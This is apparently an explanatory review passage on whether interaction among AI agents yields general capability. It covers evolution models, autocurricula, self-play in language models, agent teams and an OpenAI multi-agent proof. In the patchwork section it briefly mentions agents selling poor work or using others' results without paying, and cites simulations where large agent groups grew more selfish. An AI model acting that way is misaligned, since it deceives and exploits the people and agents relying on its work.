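In the 2024 version, González-Forero simulated evolution step by step and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). On the path to modern humans, the adult brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, even though there was never direct selection for brain size or skill.

In the model, the chance of survival is the same for everyone, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles alone. The change in brain size over a step of evolution is proportional to

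(genetic covariance between brain size and follicle count) × (strength of selection for follicles)

added up over all ages. If the covariance is zero, the brain doesn't evolve.

The covariance comes from how bodies develop. A mutation might direct more energy to the brain in childhood. If food is hard to obtain and learning continues to bring benefits, the larger brain later brings in more energy, some of which supports more follicles. The mutation then spreads because it increases fertility. Under other conditions, the same mutation might leave less energy for reproduction and disappear. So ecology and culture affect brain growth by changing how a larger brain affects fertility, while selection continues to favour more follicles.

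González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call brain size a by-product of selection for fertility, but this doesn't mean that large brains were useless or grew by accident, because the brain's skills still provide the energy. They also acknowledge that the absence of direct selection follows from the model's assumptions. If cleverer individuals were better at escaping predators, for instance, there would also be direct selection for intelligence.

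The distinction also affects how to interpret the earlier simulation of reciprocity. The covariance that McNally and colleagues measured is positive whenever larger networks leave more offspring, for whatever reason. A positive value shows that selection is increasing intelligence, but not whether the advantage is direct or comes through another trait.

### When collaboration itself takes skill

Cooperation might still favour larger brains if a partner's ability makes one's own more valuable. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) modelled this with a trait called collaborative ability, *α*. If *n* members of a group each make an effort *x*, the group achieves *n*^*α* × *x*. For a group of eight, this is 8*x* when *α* is 1 and about 12*x* when *α* is 1.2.

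Collaborative ability usually failed to evolve when groups worked against nature, for example by hunting or defending themselves from predators. Each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, and better collaboration is of little use if members hardly contribute. Collaborative ability evolved much more easily when groups competed with each other, because only effort relative to the other groups mattered and groups that lost could die out.

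Gavrilets calculated that even then, collaborative ability won't evolve if each unit of *α* lowers fitness by more than ln(*n*)/(*n* − 1), which is about 30 per cent for a group of eight. In simulations with groups of that size, the ability stayed low when each unit lowered fitness by 40 per cent and became high when the reduction was 20 per cent.

This seems to contradict González-Forero's finding that competition between groups didn't cause human brain growth, but the two models make different assumptions. González-Forero lets a partner's skill substitute for one's own. In Gavrilets's model, collaborative ability makes everyone's effort more productive, and groups survive or disappear depending on how well they do. Gavrilets also modelled only the ability to collaborate and could freely set how large a disadvantage it carried, while González-Forero estimated the energy needed for a whole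 brain. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the task. Two people looking for berries can easily rely on each other's knowledge, but two people fighting side by side may each need to understand what the other is doing.

### Costs that AI systems don't share

In these models, many of the disadvantages of a larger brain come from having a body. It makes birth more difficult, takes longer to develop and uses energy that could have gone into reproduction. An AI system isn't born, has no childhood and doesn't give up offspring to have a larger network.

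It also doesn't have to learn everything again in each generation. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that cumulative culture depends on nearly perfect copying, which is difficult for animals. A developer can copy a trained model's weights exactly, along with everything the model has learned. (Advice that one model writes for another is a much less reliable form of copying.)

Larger models still cost more to train and run, so relying on others remains tempting. If a small model can ask a larger one for help, its owner may have little reason to pay for a better one. Prices can also favour agents that think less, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, which charged for every token.

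The main difference is that evolving individuals must support their own brains, whereas developers choose the size of an AI agent's network and pay for it. In González-Forero's model, a larger brain uses more of an individual's resources, so selection favors it only if it leads to more offspring. A developer can enlarge a network whether or not the agent would gain from it in dealings with other agents. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that enlarging networks has been central to recent progress in AI. Developers did this to improve performance on tasks, without needing any social pressure. Even in an evolutionary algorithm, the designer chooses how much each neuron reduces an agent's fitness. If there is no penalty, networks can grow without being any use, and if the penalty is large enough, the benefits of reciprocity won't make up for it.

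## Has training agents against one another produced general ability?

A developer can enlarge a network at will, but a larger network still needs something to learn. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that other agents can supply it. They start with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones that get in the way, turns the game into ordinary Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

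The general argument has four steps.

1. A fixed task limits what an agent can learn, because an agent that has mastered it has no reason to change.
2. General capability therefore takes a large supply of varied tasks. Designing them by hand is slow, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".
3. Other agents that adapt keep changing the task. When a rival switches strategy, the agent's best reply changes too, and the agent has to learn how to carry out the new reply.
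4. The agent's new behaviour then changes the rival's task. A population may in this way produce its own sequence of challenges, an autocurriculum, without anyone designing it.

The third step works best when strategies are hard to carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can switch from cooperating to defecting in a single move, so it learns little from a rival's change of strategy. In a physical world, the best reply might involve learning to climb or build.

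### Challenges from rivals and from within a group

Some challenges come from rivals, as when a prey species evolves a defence and its predators have to hunt differently. Others come from holding a group together. If everyone in a fishing village is tempted to overfish, the village can punish those who do, but each villager would rather leave the punishing to someone else. The village can hire watchmen, but then someone has to check that they do their job. Leibo and colleagues suggest that each solution to a social dilemma creates another dilemma, so cooperation could also keep producing new problems to solve. Most later experiments tested competition between rivals instead.

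Neither kind of challenge is sure to keep producing new skills. A population can keep relearning the same strategies, like the learners that cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Programs that train against copies of themselves, called self-play, can also cycle if they forget how to beat old strategies, so designers usually make them play earlier versions too. In a game with few strategies, the agents may settle at a Nash equilibrium.

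Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that other animals have rivals and groups but haven't accumulated inventions as humans have. They attribute the difference to our long cultural memory, which lets each generation build on earlier discoveries. On their account, then, interaction isn't enough for inventions to accumulate unless there is also a way to preserve them.

By 2019, self-play had produced programs that played Go better than any human. But skill at Go is useful only for playing Go, so the question was whether agents could learn something from each other that also helped with other tasks.

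### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested this at OpenAI with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Nobody earned anything for touching the objects, but the agents learned to use them:

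| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
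| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

The hiders also learned to share the work. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. But each team shared a reward, so its members faced no social dilemma.

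Baker and colleagues then trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had earlier been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked places. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

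The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although the hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in millions of games, they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up equally good at it. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the arena, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to separate from it. They also expected no further strategies to emerge in this environment. The game produced an autocurriculum, but it came to an end, and what the agents learned transferred poorly.

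### Many tasks and many partners

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind training environment that varied the game as well as the opponents. Each task combined a simulated 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Players' goals could conflict, coincide or have little to do with each other, and each agent could see only its own goal.

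The researchers trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous generation. They tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of other players. The agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test games, and the rest were impossible even for a human.

Earning some reward is a low bar, because the agent only has to be in a rewarded state for one of a task's 900 steps. Its median score was 112 per cent, where 100 per cent is the score of the best mixture of earlier agents, not of perfect play. The result is therefore better evidence that the agent can earn some reward on many tasks than that it has mastered them.

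The agent could also play games unlike those it had trained on, including capture the flag. It failed at some others, such as a task that required several ramps and one where it had to lead another player to a particular place. But 30 minutes of further training raised its average reward on a selection of hand-designed tasks from 39 to 77 per cent of the theoretical maximum. New agents given the same 30 minutes of training averaged only 9 per cent and usually earned nothing. The agent's earlier training therefore transferred to new tasks much better than training in hide-and-seek did.

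Other agents and varied tasks could both have contributed. Stooke and colleagues tested one part of the training, a filter that chose tasks of suitable difficulty. The filter rejected a task if the agent already did very well on it, if the agent couldn't reliably beat random actions, or if random actions earned too much. Without the filter, the agent's score on its harder tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

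Choosing good tasks therefore mattered a great deal. But the filter also selected stronger opponents and more competitive games as training went on, so the test doesn't separate the effect of training with other agents from the effect of varied tasks. Separating them would require a matching group of agents trained without other players, which the study didn't include.

The agent also improved at games it had never practised, including hide-and-seek. When the researchers made 13 versions from different stages of training play it against each other, first the hiders improved, then the seekers, and so on. These versions had never trained against one another, so their skills must have come from other tasks, although many of those also involved players with conflicting goals.

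In a game where each player could cooperate or try to dominate, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training continued, but tended to dominate much earlier versions of themselves. This resembles the extortion experiments, where agents cooperated with their equals and exploited weaker partners.

### Adaptability without other players

DeepMind's next project is stronger evidence about the effect of varied tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, whose main version trained without other players. Its tasks had rules that could be hidden. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when brought near each other. The agent had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, so it could discover the rules by experimenting and then use them.

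The researchers generated a pool of 25 billion tasks. As training went on, they favoured tasks where the agent seemed to have the most room to improve. On 1,000 new tasks, its score rose with more attempts in over 80 per cent of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

Agents did much worse when their training tasks were drawn at random instead of selected, or when the pool held only 200 million tasks. An agent can evidently learn to adapt to many new tasks without rivals if a program supplies enough suitable training tasks. This weakens the second step of the argument for autocurricula, because people no longer have to design every task by hand.

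The researchers trained another agent on both solo tasks and tasks with a partner that shared its goal. It improved on almost 90 per cent of its test tasks when given more attempts. But it had a larger network and different training and test tasks, so the difference between 80 and 90 per cent doesn't measure the benefit of having a partner.

Other agents might still become useful once a task generator stops producing interestingly varied tasks. The researchers found that larger networks helped less when the training tasks were simple, and suggested that multi-agent settings could provide more complexity. The Adaptive Agent was also general only within its simulated world. It failed a task that involved using one object to move another, which people could solve but which had rarely come up in its training.

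### Choosing the next task or changing the reward

More recently, researchers have used models trained on human data to choose the tasks. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, July 2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. After each stage of training, such a model watched a recording of a battle and recommended the next task.

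They then trained the teams further on three maps that hadn't appeared in the curriculum. The final win rates, averaged over five runs, were:

| How the curriculum was chosen | First map | Second map | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Model with text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |

Having the video model watch the battles and recommend tasks made a large difference on the second map, but on the first, choosing tasks at random worked about as well. The opponents were the game's built-in AI, which didn't learn. This isn't an autocurriculum in the sense that Leibo and colleagues meant, because the changing challenges came from the model's recommendations rather than from rivals that adapted.

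*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, October 2025) proposes a method closer to the original idea. Each agent has a list of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by *h*, the share of genes they have in common. In the donation game, this reward leads to Hamilton's rule, with *h* as relatedness.

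With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent with genes 111000 shares half its genes with 000000 and half with 111111, so it should cooperate with both. Those two have no genes in common and should defect against each other. Team rewards can't easily produce this pattern, because they divide agents into allies and opponents.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward on 64 simple learners, one for each possible list of six genes. Cooperation followed Hamilton's rule, as expected, since the reward makes each agent value its relatives' payoffs. They predict that in a richer world, where agents reproduce and compete for food, such rewards would create an autocurriculum of increasingly complex strategies. They left that experiment for future work, so there is no evidence yet that their method increases general capability.

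### Language models that play themselves

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether self-play in games improves language models' reasoning on other subjects. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a short negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −1, so there was nothing to gain by cooperating.

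The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores were:

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
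| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped every model, although training included no mathematics problems. Training against a fixed opponent, a small Gemini model, helped less and levelled off. Because both methods used the same games, this is the most direct evidence here that an improving opponent helps.

A simpler explanation may be that self-play helps because the two sides are evenly matched, whether or not the opponent invents new strategies. Early in training, the model lost every game against Gemini, so it had no wins to learn from. In self-play, one side nearly always wins, and the model can learn from the difference between winning and losing.

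Self-play may also mainly bring out abilities the models already have. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, but training on it alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. Such a small game can hardly teach much mathematics, but it could teach a model to use what it knows more carefully, for instance by working through a problem case by case. The three "Base" models, which had received less training in answering questions, gained 8 to 11 points, while the other two gained only 1 to 2.

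Later studies also found that games can improve reasoning, but they don't all attribute this to competition:

- **Several games.** In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests, compared with training on one game.
- **Cooperative games.** *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that models trained on competitive games did better in debates between models, while models trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, did better in teams that worked together.
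- **Advice from search.** In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model learned from a search through possible moves and their consequences. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics tests, and its win rate in unfamiliar games tripled from 15 to 45 per cent.
- **Self-set problems.** *R-Diverse* (2026) trains a model on problems generated during self-play instead of on games. It raised the same model's average from 42.6 to 52.6 on a different set of mathematics tests.

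The improvement may not continue for long. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested another kind of self-play, which works like imitation learning, and found that most of the gains came in the first three of six rounds. Competitive games don't have the built-in limit that imitation learning has, but Liu and colleagues trained for only 400 steps, too few to show whether the gains would continue.

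### How the most capable models were made

Today's most capable models didn't come from evolving societies of agents, which is the strongest evidence against the need for an autocurriculum. Their developers first pretrained large networks to predict text, mostly written by people. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' answers, including answers in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. Liu and colleagues note that people have usually chosen the problems and reward rules for this second stage.

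Companies publish few details of their training, and some may use self-play in the second stage, but by then the model has already learned a great deal from text. The language models in the self-play experiments had also learned a great deal from text beforehand, so their results don't show that games could replace pretraining. The agents in hide-and-seek and XLand started without human text, but they never learned to do anything outside their simulated worlds.

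This makes it very unlikely that training AI agents against each other is the only way to produce general capability. It is weaker evidence about whether such training could speed up further progress. A method that contributed little to the first capable models might become more useful once developers run short of good text or human-designed problems.

One reply is that human text comes from a population that cooperates and competes. People wrote much of it to teach, persuade, outdo or work with others. Leibo and colleagues don't discuss training on text, but their account of human history supports this reply. They credit achievements such as the moon landing to whole societies, and argue that cultural memory let inventions accumulate instead of being lost and rediscovered. Text is a large part of that memory. A language model may therefore benefit from a very long autocurriculum among humans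 without going through one itself.

The reply plausibly explains where the models' knowledge came from. But if it is right, developers may not need to repeat the process, because they can copy its results. Social interaction is also only one source of the knowledge in human text. People learned by observing nature and working alone too, and we can't tell from the text how much each contributed.

Even if human society was essential, a population of AI agents might not add much to what that society produced. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a pretrained model equal amounts of further training, one through self-play and the other on a well-chosen set of problems, then comparing them on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues' experiment with the DeepSeek model comes closest to this test. That model had already been trained to reason, and self-play raised its average score by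 only 1.4 points.

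## Can cooperating AI systems do what a single one cannot?

A group can have abilities that none of its members has. No single airline employee could fly the planes, maintain them, sell the tickets and run the airports. In the same way, AI agents might reach general capability as a group, even if interacting never makes any single agent more capable.

### A patchwork of specialists

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a network of agents, each too limited to count as AGI. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and they define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system built by one developer.

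In their example, one agent takes on the job of writing a financial report and divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. If only the second can search and only the fourth can run code, none of them could write the report alone.

One reason to expect specialized agents is that the best models are too expensive for most tasks, so firms often choose cheaper ones adapted to a particular job. Another is that the instructions and tools that make an agent good at one kind of work can make it worse at others. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will take longer to emerge.

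This collective ability could emerge gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly if someone introduces a better orchestrator (an agent that divides up work and assigns it). It could also emerge without an orchestrator, if agents buy skills from each other in a market. People might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a broad range of subjects.

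The hypothesis holds only if general capability is easier to assemble from parts than to build into one model. When Tomašev and colleagues made their case, most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In late 2026, single models often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. One model can also search, read documents and run code, so it could write the financial report by itself. As single models improve, fewer tasks require a group. Specialists may still be cheaper, but their lower price is no reason to expect more general AI.

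### What larger groups need

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider a later stage, when each agent is about as capable as a person. They ask whether a large collective of such agents could become superintelligent, meaning more capable than large organisations of people.

A large group of AI agents could be organised as a market or under central direction. In a market, agents follow their own incentives, and prices and auctions direct them to where they are useful. Under central direction, one agent gathers information and plans for everyone. Central direction is difficult in human organisations, which need layers of management because each manager can talk to only a few people. AI agents can exchange information much faster, and they may all be copies of one model, so a single agent might deal directly with every member of a large group.

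Genewein and colleagues attribute the abilities of human groups mainly to parallel work and specialisation. Today's AI teams often benefit only from parallel work, because their "specialists" are usually copies of a general model with different instructions. If real specialisation becomes possible, growth could reinforce itself. Specialists would need less computation for the same work, the computation saved would be used to run more agents, and a larger group would have room for narrower specialists. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this will matter much.

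Even parallel work helps only if the agents don't all fail in the same way and someone can recognise a correct answer. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one solution. But copies of the same model may share a blind spot, in which case a hundred attempts may do no better than one. Recognising a correct answer is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a business plan.

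Other tasks need the agents to share one piece of work. If a tenth of that work has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast as one. Communication also becomes harder as the group grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 10,000 form almost 50 million, so the members of a very large group can't all consult each other.

A team also uses computation that could have let one agent think for longer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between strengthening one agent and running many on the same total budget. The more a single agent improves with extra computation, the harder it is for a team to beat.

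### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

The most extensive comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and in small teams with the same tools and instructions. They gave the single agent more rounds of work than each team member to make the computation comparable.

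The teams had four structures. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, and decentralised teams debated among themselves. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let the other agents talk to each other. The table shows average success rates and how far the best and worst structures were above or below the single agent, in relative terms.

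| Task | Single agent | Best team | Best team's difference | Worst team's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Working at a command line | 34% | 35% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
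| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. But results varied widely, depending mostly on whether the task could be divided into parts. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study a company's operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all of this in sequence and made little progress on any of it.

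The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its effort on messages.

Independent teams did worst on five of the six tasks because their answers were combined without being compared. One measure of error, based on the extra work caused by coordination failures, rose 17-fold in these teams and about 4-fold in centralised ones. The increase in failed tasks was much smaller, with the teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents did.

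Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because there were exceptions on both sides of it. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45 per cent, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it was well below. If the pattern holds, a team that helps with a task today may stop helping once the models improve.

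The number of agents had no significant effect of its own in the statistical analysis. But the largest teams had only about four agents, so this is weak evidence about groups of hundreds or thousands.

The comparison may also have favoured teams. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the study matched the maximum number of rounds and the average amount of reasoning, but that it doesn't describe a strict limit on each attempt. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents. If teams did use more computation, this might explain part of their success in financial analysis, but it can't explain why they did so badly in Minecraft.

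Some measures of efficiency are also misleading. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compares teams of web developers by tokens used per agent. Suppose one agent needs 100,000 tokens for a job and two agents need 60,000 each. Use per agent falls by 40 per cent, but the team uses 20 per cent more in total.

### Learning to delegate

In these comparisons, researchers decided how each team would work. A developer can instead train a model to decide when to use a team. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

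Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem, because only one agent is learning. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so early in training Moonshot gave it extra reward for starting sub-agents. According to the company, the swarm finished some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, though not necessarily at a lower cost.

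The orchestrator learned how to divide up work, but Moonshot had rewarded it for delegating. This training didn't change the sub-agents, so they didn't learn to cooperate.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive achievement of an agent team so far is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found one that doesn't, in which a fluid under a smooth outside force reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean.

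The work took about 88 hours and went roughly as follows.

1. **Separate groups.** OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of several open problems. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. Agents could send messages only within their own group.
2. **An easier problem.** Nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.
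3. **A change of plan.** OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution.
4. **Sharing ideas.** The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance.

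The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in four days of work on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had shared this evenly, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to produce as much text, so having many agents made it possible to do this much work in four days.

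It is much less clear whether the solution needed that much work or that many agents. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group. The Euler result shows that 100 agents can solve a different hard problem, but it doesn't show how 100 agents would have done on Navier–Stokes.

Other things contributed too. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched to a version with further training during the run. People chose the problems, redirected the agents and arranged for groups to share ideas. OpenAI can't rule out that data from two mathematicians who had used its products on related problems helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

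Those mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, worked for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex before a breakthrough in August, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). By early September they had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. People working with AI assistants could therefore get important results on related questions, though more slowly.

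Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the run's cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

A fair test would give the same model the same total number of tokens but divide them among 1, 100 or 10,000 agents. Mathematics is probably a favourable case for large groups, because agents can try many approaches at once and a computer can check the result.

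### Who designed the cooperation?

People designed most of the cooperation in these teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues chose who could talk to whom, Moonshot rewarded delegation, and OpenAI formed the groups and carried ideas between them. The agents may have worked out many details themselves, such as whom to message and what to try next. But they shared a goal, so they faced a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma.

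The agents in a patchwork that emerged from a market would instead belong to different owners, and an agent might gain by selling poor work or by using others' results without paying. Large groups of such agents became more selfish in simulations by Willis and colleagues, and the contracts that helped in CoopEval need someone to enforce them. The success of 10,000 agents under one company's control is therefore weak evidence that thousands of independent agents would combine their skills as effectively.

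### A conversation inside one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a group. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text often reads like a discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these internal discussions are a large part of why these models reason well.

Researchers collected the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They compared it with answers from related models without the same reasoning training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four features of conversation in the text: questions and answers, shifts to a new perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations of them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human's.

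For the same problem and a similar length of text, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own earlier assumptions and tried alternatives, while its counterpart went straight on to a wrong answer.

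Gemini also estimated how many "voices" each text contained and gave each one a personality. In a test on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the real numbers (a correlation of 0.86). Because these debates did have several speakers, the test shows that Gemini can separate voices when they exist, but not that a model's working contains several of them.

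To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim, Lai and colleagues changed the activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They broke this activity down into 32,768 features and picked one that is active on words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise. They amplified or suppressed that feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to make a target number from a given set of numbers. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

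Amplifying the feature doubled the model's accuracy on 1,024 problems, from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8 per cent.

Surprise may help because a model that writes "Oh!" or "Wait" is likely to go back and check its work, which is a simpler explanation than conversation. Amplifying the feature made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often. Random conversational features also helped, but they raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than random features unrelated to conversation, so most of the improvement seems specific to the feature the researchers picked.

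### Rewarding only the right answer

Kim, Lai and colleagues then tested whether conversation would develop without any reward for it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to play Countdown. Correct answers made up 90 per cent of the reward and correct formatting the other 10 per cent.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and disagreements also became more frequent in the model's working. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120, the working seemed to contain two characters who referred to themselves as "we".

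In another experiment, copies of the model were first trained to imitate worked solutions. Some saw solutions written as dialogues between several characters, and others saw solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Model | Step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after single-voice solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
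| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue helped these models learn faster, but Qwen without any dialogue training eventually caught up and became more conversational along the way. The dialogues may also have contained more checking and more failed attempts than the single-voice solutions, and both could help whether or not different characters are speaking. Kim, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and simple tasks.

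The conversational style wasn't entirely new either. Qwen had already learned from large amounts of human text, which includes many conversations and arguments. Reinforcement learning may have made this style more common because writing that way led to correct answers.

### Are the voices cooperating?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) build a much wider claim on these experiments, which two of them helped carry out. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that each earlier leap came from a new way of combining minds, such as language, writing or institutions. They think the next leap will come from societies of people and AI agents, not from a single enormous mind.

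Some researchers imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy a different part and then combines the results. A copy that gets stuck could divide its own part in the same way. They also argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because judges, lawyers and juries have clear roles, whoever fills them, and a society of agents may need similar roles.

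The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the claim by Evans and colleagues that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy of reasoning models on hard problems. The direct tests used small models, mostly on one arithmetic game, and suppressing the surprise feature lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Evans and colleagues also write that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but some comparative studies find that diet predicts brain size better than group size does.

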